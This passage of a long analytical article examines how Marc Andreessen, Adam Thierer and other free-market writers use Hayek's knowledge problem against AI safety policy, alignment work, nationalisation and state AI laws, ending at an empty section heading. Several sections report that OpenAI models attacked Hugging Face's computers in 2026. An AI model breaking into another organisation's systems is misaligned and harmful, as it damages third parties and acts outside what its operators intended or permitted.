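The manifesto grew out of an essay that dealt directly with AI policy. Andreessen told an interviewer that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). If he thought Hayek's argument counted against AI safety policy, the essay was the obvious place to say so.

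Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) never mentions Hayek. The free-market writers he cites are Milton Friedman, Henry Hazlitt and Frédéric Bastiat, all to argue that machines do not destroy jobs in the long run. He bases his argument against regulation on a story economists tell about the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" campaigned for the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and "Bootleggers" made fortunes selling alcohol illegally while the ban kept out legal competitors. Andreessen thinks AI regulation has both kinds of supporter. The Baptists fear a catastrophe, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if licences and other barriers kept out start-ups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use.

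Andreessen thinks the Bootleggers usually win. He cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but he says the big banks used it to their advantage and are now much larger. This is only one case, and the banks' growth doesn't by itself show that the law caused it. Still, it is reasonable to worry that regulation will favor large companies, because they can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones and have more influence over the people who write the rules.

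Hayek's knowledge problem, which can affect even an incorruptible regulator, is different from regulatory capture, where an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. A regulator who knew everything about AI could still do favours for the largest companies. Fear of capture is a reason to exempt small developers from a rule, or to keep the biggest companies out of drafting it, while the knowledge problem, where it applies, is a reason to leave the decision with developers and users of any size.

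Andreessen comes nearest to Hayek when discussing restrictions on what chatbots may say. He warns of a "small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers", and reports that their opponents find them arrogant and presumptuous. Hayek also disliked social engineering, but Andreessen's objection is that a narrow group would impose its morality on everyone else, which would be just as bad even if the group were well informed. He answers fears of extinction differently, arguing that an AI is not alive and so cannot want to kill anyone. He adds that stopping AI from spreading would require a world government to monitor every computer. This is an argument against a worldwide ban, but it hardly applies to a rule that covers only a few large companies.

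The essay ends with a plan that is partly surprising from an admirer of Hayek. Companies and open-source developers should build as fast as they can, and start-ups should get neither obstacles nor help from the state. But governments should also work "in partnership" with the private sector on defences against misuse, and on malnutrition, disease and climate. To keep China from dominating AI, the United States should use its companies, scientists and governments "in concert" to bring about Western dominance. The plan gives the state a large part in choosing where technology should go, though it falls well short of central planning in Hayek's sense because nobody would direct the whole economy. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating a copy of Andreessen's essay, objects that Andreessen welcomes government money for companies like his but rejects government regulation.

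a16z's later policy writing stays close to the manifesto. *The Little Tech Agenda* attributes monopolies to regulatory capture and says the motto of every monopoly is, "We don't care, because we don't have to," a line Andreessen had used in the manifesto. *The Precautionary Empire* criticizes SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. The firm says the bill would have banned open source, required audits that were virtually impossible to pass, and created sweeping liability. It blames lawmakers who failed to rein in a few big platforms and now treat every new industry as if it were one of them. Readers can check the claims about what the bill would do against its text, which they can't do with a general appeal to the limits of knowledge.

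### The religion of the engineers

Some critics accept that Andreessen gets Hayek's 1945 essay roughly right but say he overlooks the rest of Hayek's work. The political scientist Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted 113 uses of "we believe" in the manifesto and read it as the creed of a religion of progress. He points out that Hayek fiercely criticized that kind of religion.

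It belonged to the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, an early nineteenth-century French thinker who wanted an elite to rebuild society on scientific lines. Hayek studied them for a history of how science and technology had influenced social thought, but according to Econlib he never finished it. One part became *The Counter-Revolution of Science*, which has a chapter on the Saint-Simonians called "The Religion of the Engineers". According to The Daily Economy's *École Polytechnique*, Hayek traced their arrogance to the school of that name, which was founded during the French Revolution. He was just as hard on the philosopher Auguste Comte, who coached students for the school. Comte despised people who admired the wisdom of nature, and was certain that a few competent engineers could design a better organism. He thought human society was even less perfect and so needed their help even more.

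Farrell compares the manifesto to a Saint-Simonian journal that declared it humanity's destiny to exploit and modify external nature to its greatest advantage. Andreessen writes that "we are the apex predator; the lightning works for us". Farrell says the new religion glorifies markets where Saint-Simonianism glorified the state, but each dismisses present disagreements in favor of a grand vision of the future and treats anyone who objects as an enemy of progress. He repeated the charge a year later in Programmable Mutter's *What went wrong with the Silicon Valley right*, where he describes markets and AI as having replaced the state as objects of worship.

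The likeness is real, but the passages Farrell compares are about mastering nature, which Hayek did not object to. *Engineers and Planners*, an extract from the same book, explains that he objected to central planning because it treats a whole society as an engineer treats a bridge. The engineer has one goal, a known stock of materials and control over everyone's work, so he can finish the whole design in his head before construction starts. Hayek thought central planners acted as if one person could know a society that completely. He added that he was criticising only this misuse of science, not scientists working in their own fields. Andreessen wants many companies to compete with many designs, so he agrees with Hayek about who should do the planning, which was the question that mattered most to Hayek.

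Another passage from Hayek supports Farrell's case better. Hayek thought engineers tend to treat whatever they are used to maximising, such as power from a machine, as good in itself, and forget that capital is scarce. Suppose a power station costs $100 million and saves $5 million a year indefinitely. If borrowing were free, it would eventually pay for itself. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, the savings are worth $125 million today (5 ÷ 0.04), so it is still worth building. At 8 per cent, they are worth only $62.5 million, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The power station is equally well engineered in each case, so the engineer can't tell whether it is worth building without knowing the interest rate.

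In his section on energy, Andreessen sounds very much like Hayek's engineer. He wants to raise the whole world to American levels of energy use and then multiply that by a thousand, and he doesn't ask what else people might prefer to do with the capital. He praises President Nixon's 1973 call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, but a national target for the number of plants is a plan. A defender could answer that Andreessen only wants the government to stop obstructing nuclear power, since he complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" it. In that case the right number of plants is whatever investors choose to build, which may be nowhere near 1,000.

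James Pethokoukis responds to the charge that all this is faith by arguing that it is textbook economics. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, published in Faster, Please!, he explains that technology raises productivity, which raises output and, in turn, incomes. Technology has to come first because adding more of the same equipment brings diminishing returns. A farmer's second tractor adds less than the first and the tenth adds almost nothing, so a country cannot keep growing just by buying more of them. He quotes the "discovery machine" passage as a description of the system that produces new technology best.

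This is a good answer to anyone who denies that technology made the world richer, but Farrell had a different complaint. He draws on *Power and Progress*, by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, to argue that who gains from a technology depends on politics, and that employers who use AI to replace or watch their workers are making a choice. Pethokoukis himself gives government "a big role", such as paying for early research that companies tend to neglect. A reader could accept every step of his argument and still want someone to test AI models for dangerous abilities. His further view, that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to keep things as they are, would count against such tests. That view reverses the precautionary principle, and growth economics doesn't establish it.

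Following the political theorist Corey Robin, Farrell says Hayek expected rich elites to play a crucial part in guiding an apparently decentralised system, a view that suits founders who hope to shape the world. He therefore does not think Hayek was simply misused. On this reading, Andreessen is closer to Hayek, and Hayek is less democratic, than someone who had read only the 1945 essay would guess.

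### Planning inside firms

Munger (2023) published *Accelerationism is Terrorism* a day after the manifesto appeared. He calls the manifesto far too stupid to engage with, but still responds to its use of Hayek. He agrees that Soviet-style planning is no answer. However, he says Hayek's argument overwhelms every centralised system only if "centralized" has a "vapid" definition, because large hierarchies already organise much of a market economy.

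He relies on two Nobel-winning economists, Ronald Coase and Herbert Simon. In the 1930s, Coase asked why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating contracts, so it is sometimes cheaper to employ a person and tell him what to do. Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because almost everyone is an employee.

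Hayek had an answer to this in 1945, when he noted that even a large mechanised factory depends on the market for roof tiles, stationery and a thousand other things it cannot make itself. *Engineers and Planners* adds that the engineer can treat his job as complete in itself only because the market gives him prices to work with.

Munger's objection does little to weaken Hayek's argument, since Hayek never denied that firms plan. It is a stronger objection to Andreessen, who wrote that the centre knows nothing. Head offices know enough to run supermarkets and airlines. AI companies decide centrally which models to train and spend enormous sums on those decisions. Venture capitalists like Andreessen choose which start-ups to fund while far removed from the customers, which would make no sense if all actual information lay with the people closest to the buyer.

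It also affects the case against AI safety policy. If a head office can plan because it is surrounded by a market, so can a regulator, who can look up prices, read company reports and ask developers questions. Andreessen's best reply is in his paragraph on market discipline. A firm that plans badly loses money and may close, while an agency that writes a bad rule may keep both the rule and its budget. This is a fair point about incentives and a reason to give rules an expiry date or outside review, but it shows less about whether the agency knew enough to write the rule.

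Munger himself proposes forbidding language models to use first-person pronouns, partly to protect human dignity and partly to prove that the public can still act. The rule may seem silly, but it is far from central planning, because enforcing it would not require anyone to know how much tin, or any other good, the economy needs.

### Conscious and deliberate propulsion

The manifesto's definition of accelerationism fits worse with Hayek than any other sentence in it. Andreessen defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", meant to ensure "the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns". That law is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that technological advances build on one another and so come ever faster. Munger objects that a law of nature shouldn't need people to fulfil it, and asks who passed the law if it is a human one.

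In 1945 Hayek warned those who "clamor for 'conscious direction'" and cannot believe that something nobody designed could solve problems beyond anyone's conscious powers. He then quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances by increasing the number of things people can do without thinking about them. A Hayekian who trusted the market to find the right speed for AI would have to accept whatever speed it found, even if customers and insurers turned cautious and development slowed. Andreessen, by contrast, has decided in advance that development should speed up.

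One defence of Andreessen is that a thousand founders can each push their own company as hard as possible without anyone directing the overall result. He also writes that change happens only at the margin and that techno-optimists are not utopians. On that reading, "conscious and deliberate" describes the attitude of individuals, and Hayek never asked individuals to hold back. The defence holds for most of the manifesto. It fits the June essay less well, because that essay has governments, scientists and companies working together to drive Western AI to dominance, which requires someone to choose the goal.

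The Center for Growth and Opportunity, which is firmly on Andreessen's side, says that he "properly recites" Hayek and Sowell on the limits of central control. But Andreessen also paraphrases the 1909 *Futurist Manifesto* by the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, another of his patron saints. In his version, technology must violently attack the unknown and make its forces "bow before man". The Center sees this as what the political scientist James C. Scott called high modernism, an extreme confidence in technical progress and in the mastery of nature, including human nature. High modernists, it says, want to raze the past and rebuild society from first principles. It concedes that these passages are in clear tension with the ones based on Sowell, and it calls the quotation an "unforced error".

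The confidence in that quotation also appears in the manifesto's passages on energy, population and the endless upward spiral, so deleting the quotation would not remove it. Hayek, by contrast, closed his discussion of engineers and planners with a quotation in which humility is the great lesson of science and man "never will be the god before whom he must bow down".

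## Adam Thierer's "What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety", September 2026

Andreessen attacked central planning and AI safety in the same section of his manifesto without explaining what they had in common. Adam Thierer offered an explanation in *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, published in City Journal on 29 September 2026. He argues that wanting to align AI with human values repeats central planners' mistake of treating society as a problem with a calculable answer. Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, and has worked at similar organisations since 1991.

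Thierer was writing at the end of a difficult summer for AI companies. OpenAI models had attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In July the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it at first, and Thierer put the number at over 1,300 by late September.

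Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, then resigned from Anthropic and posted that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, supported him and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown in September. McGarry (2026), in *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses*, quotes him as wanting to pace the advance of AI's capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". McGarry suspects that Amodei also wants to protect Anthropic from competition, the motive Andreessen attributes to his Bootleggers. Townhall's *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI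 and Elon Musk also asked for a federal framework, and that more than half of Americans favoured a pause.

### From the calculation debate to alignment

Thierer's argument against all this has four steps:

- The alignment debate contains "echoes" of the socialist calculation debate and of the planners who took part in it.
- Alignment is not "a computable math equation".
- People who treat it as one end up with authoritarian proposals, as earlier planners did.
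- No central authority can say, on everyone's behalf, whose values an AI should be aligned with.

He puts the last of these as two questions: "Aligned with whose values? Imposed by whose authority?" For support, he borrows the phrase "fatal conceit" and quotes the end of Hayek's Nobel lecture. In the quoted passage, which comes a little after Hayek compares a good policymaker to a gardener, Hayek warns that anyone who strives to control society may become "the destroyer of a civilization which no brain has designed".

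The proposals Thierer lists include moratoria on AI development, possibly enforced by global treaties; "kill switches" that would let governments take control of AI systems; nationalisation of the leading laboratories; "golden shares" giving governments a stake in them; licensing modelled on the FDA, which approves drugs in the United States; and more than 1,800 bills in state legislatures. He writes that fears about alignment are central to all of these.

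That is hard to believe of several of them. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that people also want public ownership to protect jobs or share the profits of AI. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer himself divided AI regulation into existential risk, conduct and bias, and controls on particular sectors. Alignment matters a great deal to existential risk but very little to, say, a state law on how schools may use AI. So even if his argument succeeds, it covers only part of his list.

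The comparison with the calculation debate is also loose. Lange's board would have lacked facts scattered across a whole economy. An engineer aligning a model is much more like Hayek's bridge-builder than his central planner, because she has the model in front of her and can copy it, give every copy the same task, change one detail and see what happens.

The one real parallel is that anyone who hoped to write all human values into one formula for an AI to maximise would have to know what everybody wants, like the imaginary planner at the start of Hayek's 1945 essay. But AI companies mostly don't work like that. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, without having to say what makes an answer good, and developers train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Developers turned to this method partly because nobody could write the rules down, which is close to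 Hayek's reason for thinking that planners could not collect what a shipper or a factory manager knows. Thierer is right that alignment is not an equation, but many of the people he is arguing with would agree.

Models themselves may also be too complex for anyone to predict in detail. Lomasky (2025), in *Hayek's Rules for AI*, applies Hayek's theory of complexity to language models, which she treats as emergent systems. If she is right, even a model's developers can foresee only the general pattern of its behaviour. That would support Thierer's case against officials who claim to have a recipe for safe AI. It would also mean that a company releasing a model does not fully know how it will behave, and the obvious way to learn more is to test it.

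### Who is pretending to know?

Thierer's claim about authoritarian proposals gets the reasoning behind some of them backwards. If alignment were an equation that companies could solve, nobody would need a pause. People ask for a moratorium because they think nobody yet knows how to align a much more capable system. Amodei wanted to give risk prevention time to keep up because he thought it was in danger of falling behind. He may be wrong, but he was admitting ignorance, whereas Hayek accused the planners of claiming knowledge they did not have.

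A pause also requires some confidence that the danger is large, that waiting will reduce it, and that the delay will do less harm than it prevents. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is one researcher's estimate, and Prospect complains that the press showed very little interest in where such claims came from.

McGarry gives a good example of a failed expert forecast. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, predicted the end of human radiologists. Ten years later the profession employs people at record rates, and Hinton has said that he was ignorant of important facts. Hayek would have expected this kind of mistake. Hinton understood neural networks as well as anyone alive, but the number of radiologists hospitals need also depends on what radiologists do all day, which the hospitals knew better than he did.

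This discredits some of Hinton's warnings about AI more than others. To forecast mass unemployment, he again needs to know about thousands of workplaces. But other experts can check a warning that a model can break into other companies' computers, because that warning is about the model itself.

### Aligning a model and aligning a society

Most of Thierer's case depends on changing what "alignment" refers to, from AI models, which engineers can align, to a whole society, which only a government could try to align. He defines it as the process by which AI laboratories try to make their systems behave consistently with human goals and values, but soon afterwards he writes about "global elites" who would guide humanity's technological future.

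Philosophers and economists have separated the questions that Thierer treats as one. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, distinguish the technical problem of making an AI act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of which values those should be. Korinek and Balwit, in *Aligned with Whom?*, instead distinguish direct alignment, which concerns whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals, from social alignment, which also takes account of everyone else.

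The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of direct alignment. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted OpenAI's models to break into another company, and nobody had to define human values to see that something had gone wrong. A rule could require developers to test for such behaviour without anyone having to answer "whose values?"

The question does come back when a system does exactly what its operator wants. A model that helps a burglar choose a house is perfectly aligned with the burglar. To prevent that, someone has to decide which requests the model should refuse, and people disagree about many of those decisions. Suppose three people must agree on whether an AI model should answer questions about illegal drugs fully, answer them with a warning, or refuse.

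| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Full answer | Warning | Refusal |
| Teacher | Warning | Refusal | Full answer |
| Parent | Refusal | Full answer | Warning |

The parent thinks warnings only make drugs sound exciting. The nurse and the parent prefer a full answer to a warning. The nurse and the teacher prefer a warning to a refusal. But the teacher and the parent prefer a refusal to a full answer. Whichever option a regulator picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

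Mathematicians call this the Condorcet paradox. It supports Thierer in a way the knowledge problem does not, because even a regulator who knows everyone's preferences has no majority to follow. Hayek made the related argument in *The Road to Serfdom* that a single plan for all of society would need a complete ranking of everyone's needs, and that no such ranking exists.

If each of the three can use a different model, though, each gets their first choice. That is a good argument for many competing models, and it suggests the most charitable reading of Thierer. If a few models answer most people's questions, an authority that sets those models' values will influence what people read and believe. Hayek thought morals developed without a designer, and a licensing body that fixed one set of values in every model would make it harder for anyone to try out others. On this reading, Thierer keeps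 engineering and politics distinct and predicts that a government in charge of the engineering would use it for political ends. He does call technical alignment a possible "pretext" for political control.

This is a serious objection to an official list of opinions that models may express, and to state ownership of the laboratories. It is a much weaker objection to rules on hacking or weapons. The nurse, the teacher and the parent can disagree about every cell of that table and still agree that no model should help anyone make a nerve agent. Letting each of them choose a different model would not help, because one person's choice could kill the other two.

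Thierer's question about authority is also awkward when governments stay out, because the executives of a few companies then choose the values for very large numbers of users. Those users can switch to a competitor, which citizens can't do under a single national rule, but people who never used the model have no such choice.

### Permissionless innovation

Thierer is best known for his alternative, permissionless innovation, which he has promoted for much longer than he has written about alignment. Under this policy default, people may release new technology without prior approval, and the law deals with harms afterwards. *Law Proofing the Future* cites his 2014 book of that title for its attack on a "precautionary mindset" that lets fear of hypothetical worst cases guide policy. In the R Street Institute interview, he called the precautionary principle the "mother, may I" approach and blamed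 it for nuclear power being regulated out of existence.

Thierer's default allows exceptions. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises them as cases where a technology poses a "concrete, near-term threat". He was more exact in the interview, saying that the case for precaution is stronger when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

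Extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic, but even on Hubinger's estimate it is not highly probable. This matters because Thierer treats probability and severity as separate conditions, while an insurer would multiply them. A 90 per cent chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people means 900 expected deaths, while a 1 per cent chance of one that kills a million means 10,000. Someone who insisted on high probability would act on the first danger and ignore the second, even though the second is larger.

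Thierer could reply that nobody can measure a 1 per cent chance of something that has never happened, and that multiplying probabilities by deaths lets people justify almost any rule by imagining a big enough disaster. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average. The worry about invented numbers is fair, but it is also a reason to find out how large the danger is. The permissionless default makes that harder if it rules out requiring tests before release.

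In testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Thierer (2024) proposed policies to put this default into practice. He asked for a "learning period moratorium", which would pause new regulation rather than AI. Congress would not create a general AI regulator, licensing system or open-ended liability, and it would override state laws that interfered with a national market. Existing laws on civil rights, consumer protection and national security would still apply. Congress would also require 439 federal departments to check whether their rules already covered the feared harms and whether those rules were holding AI back, so that it could fill any gaps with narrow measures.

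Thierer told the committee that AI policy should rest on "patience and humility", the lesson he later took from the Nobel lecture, but he did not mention Hayek. He also said that the moratorium would help people gain knowledge by testing predictions and policies before making new rules. These positions are in some tension, since overriding state laws stops the states from testing their own policies. Jezos had praised American states for trying different responses to COVID. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, start from ideas much like Hayek's and want a federalist structure that relies mainly on private governance and "soft law", meaning standards without legal force.

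Thierer (2025) answered this objection when he testified to a House subcommittee on 18 September. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills across the country, including over 130 in New York and almost 50 in California. He argued that states cannot serve as laboratories for policy if one or two large ones effectively set the rules for everybody, because companies will build their products to satisfy the strictest rules. That is plausible for laws about a model that a company sells in the same form everywhere, but less plausible for laws about how local police may use one.

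Thierer drew the same distinction. He wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones, partly because state officials "lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence" available to federal officials. He thought the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation should oversee those models' safety and security, and that Congress could give them more authority and money to do it. The states would keep authority over subjects where "local knowledge and experience is more relevant", such as policing, schools and elections.

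Thierer did not name Hayek on this occasion either, but he came close to Hayek's distinction between scientific and local knowledge by assigning the scientific questions about AI to a central body and many of the local ones to the states. He would also consider "light-touch" federal rules on transparency and liability if they passed a strict cost-benefit analysis. A stricter Hayekian might ask how an agency would learn the costs and benefits. But because Thierer trusts a federal centre to oversee frontier models, he cannot also hold that all central oversight of AI is a pretence of knowledge. He needs an argument about what the overseers may do, which he could base on his worries about licensing and political control.

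The R Street Institute essay on nationalisation that Thierer links to from City Journal does name Hayek. It mentions that he dedicated *The Road to Serfdom* to "the socialists of all parties" and describes markets as a discovery process. Hayek's arguments fit nationalisation better than they fit alignment, because if the government part-owned the laboratories, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support.

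In September 2026, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, supported Thierer's preference for existing law. He told Politico that the law on cyberattacks was already working well and mainly needed to be enforced and adapted to AI. Townhall gives his view particular weight because his company was the victim of the attack. His view deserves some weight, but Hugging Face also has an interest in avoiding strict licensing, which could threaten the open models it distributes. Penalties after the event also work best when the victim survives and the culprit can pay, as in this attack. Both conditions may fail for the irreversible harms for which Thierer makes an exception.

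Thierer has influenced people who take those harms more seriously than he does. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, Toner (2025) credits him with recommending Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which helped Toner work out what was wrong with some AI safety proposals.

The appeal to Hayek also spread quickly among conservative outlets. On 30 September, the morning after Thierer's essay appeared, RedState published Clark's (2026) *The Pretense of Knowledge Now Meets AI Safety*, which took up the theme of Hayek's Nobel lecture. The timing suggests that Clark got the idea from Thierer, although the phrase "pretense of knowledge" has been in circulation since 1974. RedState advertised the article as an account of Hayek's insights into AI safety and "the limits of knowledge in managing complex systems". Neither that summary nor the headline mentions alignment, the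 one idea Thierer added to connect Hayek with AI safety.

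## Free-market essays on state laws, nationalisation and UN governance, 2024 to 2026

Thierer used Hayek's argument against alignment, but other free-market writers have used it against more familiar ideas, such as state laws, European regulation and public ownership. Jeffrey Depp, a lawyer at the Committee for Justice, a conservative legal group in Washington, did so several times in 2026. Two of his essays, *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* and *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, appeared on Truth on the Market, the blog of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE).

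The American Institute for Economic Research's Daily Economy published *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* in December 2025. *AI in a Free Society* appeared in Law & Liberty, the Liberty Fund's online magazine. *AI Regulation*, an essay from February 2026, pairs Hayek with Joseph Schumpeter, whose reasoning Hayek criticised in 1945.

| Essay | Claim taken from Hayek | Target | Recommendation |
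|---|---|---|---|
| Depp, on natural ignorance | Knowledge problem | State AI laws and federal oversight | Competition, experiment and official humility, though not a "regulatory vacuum" |
| Depp, on the GPU cluster | Discovery and the fatal conceit | A bill to put half of AI companies' shares in a public fund | Leave ownership and development to the market |
| The Daily Economy | Dispersed knowledge and spontaneous order | A single federal standard for AI | Congress should override state limits on AI and add no federal ones |
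| Law & Liberty | Fatal conceit | Heavy regulation in general | Light rules and existing criminal law |
| *AI Regulation* | Knowledge problem | The EU's AI Act and rules for "safe AI" | Open entry for new firms and stable rules |

### Nationalisation in two senses

The "nationalization" in The Daily Economy's title refers to reports that President Trump would replace state AI laws with one federal standard. *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, uses the word in its ordinary sense of public ownership. It argues that the public built AI and should own it, and that the state should take over the industry if taxpayers have to bail it out.

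Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a bill that would give a sovereign wealth fund half the equity of AI companies, including data centres and makers of advanced robots, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). The president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners, and the fund would pay Americans a 5 per cent annual dividend. It would also receive half of any new shares a company issued. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the fund holds 50. To give its staff 10 new shares, the company would have to issue 20, because the fund would take the other 10. The fund would still own half, but the original private owners would hold 50 shares out of 120, or about 42 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent without the rule.

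Depp replies that data are worth little until entrepreneurs discover what to do with them, and that the bill treats the raw material as if it were the product. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary, he also objects that a commission cannot find one coherent public interest where people want conflicting things, and that the threat of confiscation would lead firms to organise around the bill's threshold instead of their customers. The share example shows why investors would worry.

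Hayek's argument applies well to this bill, mainly because the fund would have voting rights. The same commissioners would vote at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would influence both sides whenever the two companies compete. To vote well, they would need to judge which lines of research were promising before anyone had tried them, and Hayek explained in his 1968 lecture why nobody can do this. A fund that only collected dividends would need to know very little about AI.

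Even so, the bill would not amount to central planning as Hayek described it in 1945. AI companies would still buy chips and electricity at market prices, and no authority would direct the rest of the economy. Full nationalisation of the laboratories would be closer to central planning, because officials would choose the projects as well as vote on them.

### The United Nations

In September 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the General Assembly that only an international framework could stop a race to the bottom on AI safety. A few weeks earlier, a scientific panel he convened had warned that computing power and talent were dangerously concentrated in a few companies and countries. A critic from the Austrian school of economics, the tradition of Mises and Hayek, answered that no committee in Geneva or New York could collect the local, shifting knowledge an economy depends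 on, and compared the UN's plans to the five-year plans of the twentieth century.

The comparison fits the panel poorly, because the panel gathers scientific findings, which Hayek was willing to leave to well-chosen experts, and cannot tell anyone what to produce. It fits the proposed Global Fund for AI better, because whoever ran the fund would have to decide which countries and projects most deserved the money. The critic's best evidence is that the World Health Organization waited weeks to declare COVID an international emergency, and that diplomatic sensitivities about a powerful member state visibly shaped its statements. That is a serious charge against international bodies, but it does not show that they lack knowledge, since an organisation that keeps quiet for diplomatic reasons may know well what is happening.

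Hayek supported an international authority. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he wrote that it should not direct what nations do, but "must be able to restrain them from action which will damage others". Its powers would be "mainly of a negative kind", and law would have to limit them strictly. Although he was thinking chiefly of trade barriers and war, a treaty that stopped one country's laboratories from endangering its neighbours would fit his description much better than a body that shared out the world's chips.

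Hayek was less keen on making such an authority worldwide. He thought the League of Nations was weak because its founders had tried to include every country, and that a smaller, stronger league might have kept the peace better. This is a reason to avoid making AI rules at the UN, but it is compatible with having such rules. The critic mentions that only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres, so a useful agreement might need far fewer signatories than the UN has members.

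### The fatal conceit and the precautionary principle

Law & Liberty accuses regulators of trying to design the outcome of AI before it has developed. It calls this the fatal conceit and, in the next sentence, the precautionary principle, but these are nearly opposite attitudes. An official who keeps a drug off the market until the trials finish is admitting ignorance, even if patients die waiting, and so are the people who call for a pause in AI.

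The essay makes a better argument when it borrows guidelines from *Technologies of Freedom*, a 1983 book by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool. He wanted the law to act only after publication, with the burden of proof on the would-be regulator. He was writing about electronic speech, where readers can answer a bad article with a better one. The principle applies easily to chatbot answers about politics, but it is harder to apply to a model that can break into computers, because victims can't undo the damage by arguing back.

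*AI Regulation* claims more specifically that nobody can know the best model designs, training data or safety protocols in advance, and that rules freeze innovation into "one approved path". This is a good objection to laws that prescribe a method, but some laws leave the method open. Utah's HB 286, a bill introduced by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia in 2026, would have required large developers to write and publish their own safety plans and to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Under such a law, companies could still try different protocols.

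The essay also warns, as Andreessen does, that regulation keeps small firms out, but the Utah bill put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. Although the essay recommends "stable rules" over official discretion, a law that requires every large developer to publish a plan can be as stable as one that imposes no duties on them.

### The moratorium of 2025 and its successors

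Most of the American argument has been about which level of government should make the rules. Federal preemption means that a national law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz added to the budget bill a measure that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

Congress usually overrides state laws to replace them with a federal rule. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, this measure would have blocked most state AI laws without replacing them. The Reason Foundation, which supported the measure, stressed that it exempted "generally applicable" laws, so a state could still have prosecuted someone who used AI to commit fraud. Conservatives disagreed about whether this exemption was enough. The Heritage Foundation's *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy* argues that the attempt violated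 federalist principles and backfired by alienating "pro-family conservatives".

Republican lawmakers tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, but Congress still did not act. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Daily Economy had feared a new regulatory framework for federal agencies to enforce, but the order mostly affected the states. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, welcomed it in *Trump’s AI order* as "preempting the states without unleashing Washington".

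An executive order cannot override state laws the way a federal statute can. The privacy group EPIC has responded to each step by arguing that neither the president nor an agency may cancel state laws on their own authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers opposed a three-year freeze.

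Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would stop states from adding obligations for them on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

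This arrangement is called floor preemption. If the federal law gave companies 30 days to report an incident, a state could require a report within 15 days but could not allow 60. Time limits are easy to compare, but it will be harder to say whether a strict audit every two years is more protective than a lighter one every year. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI laws.

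### Should the states experiment?

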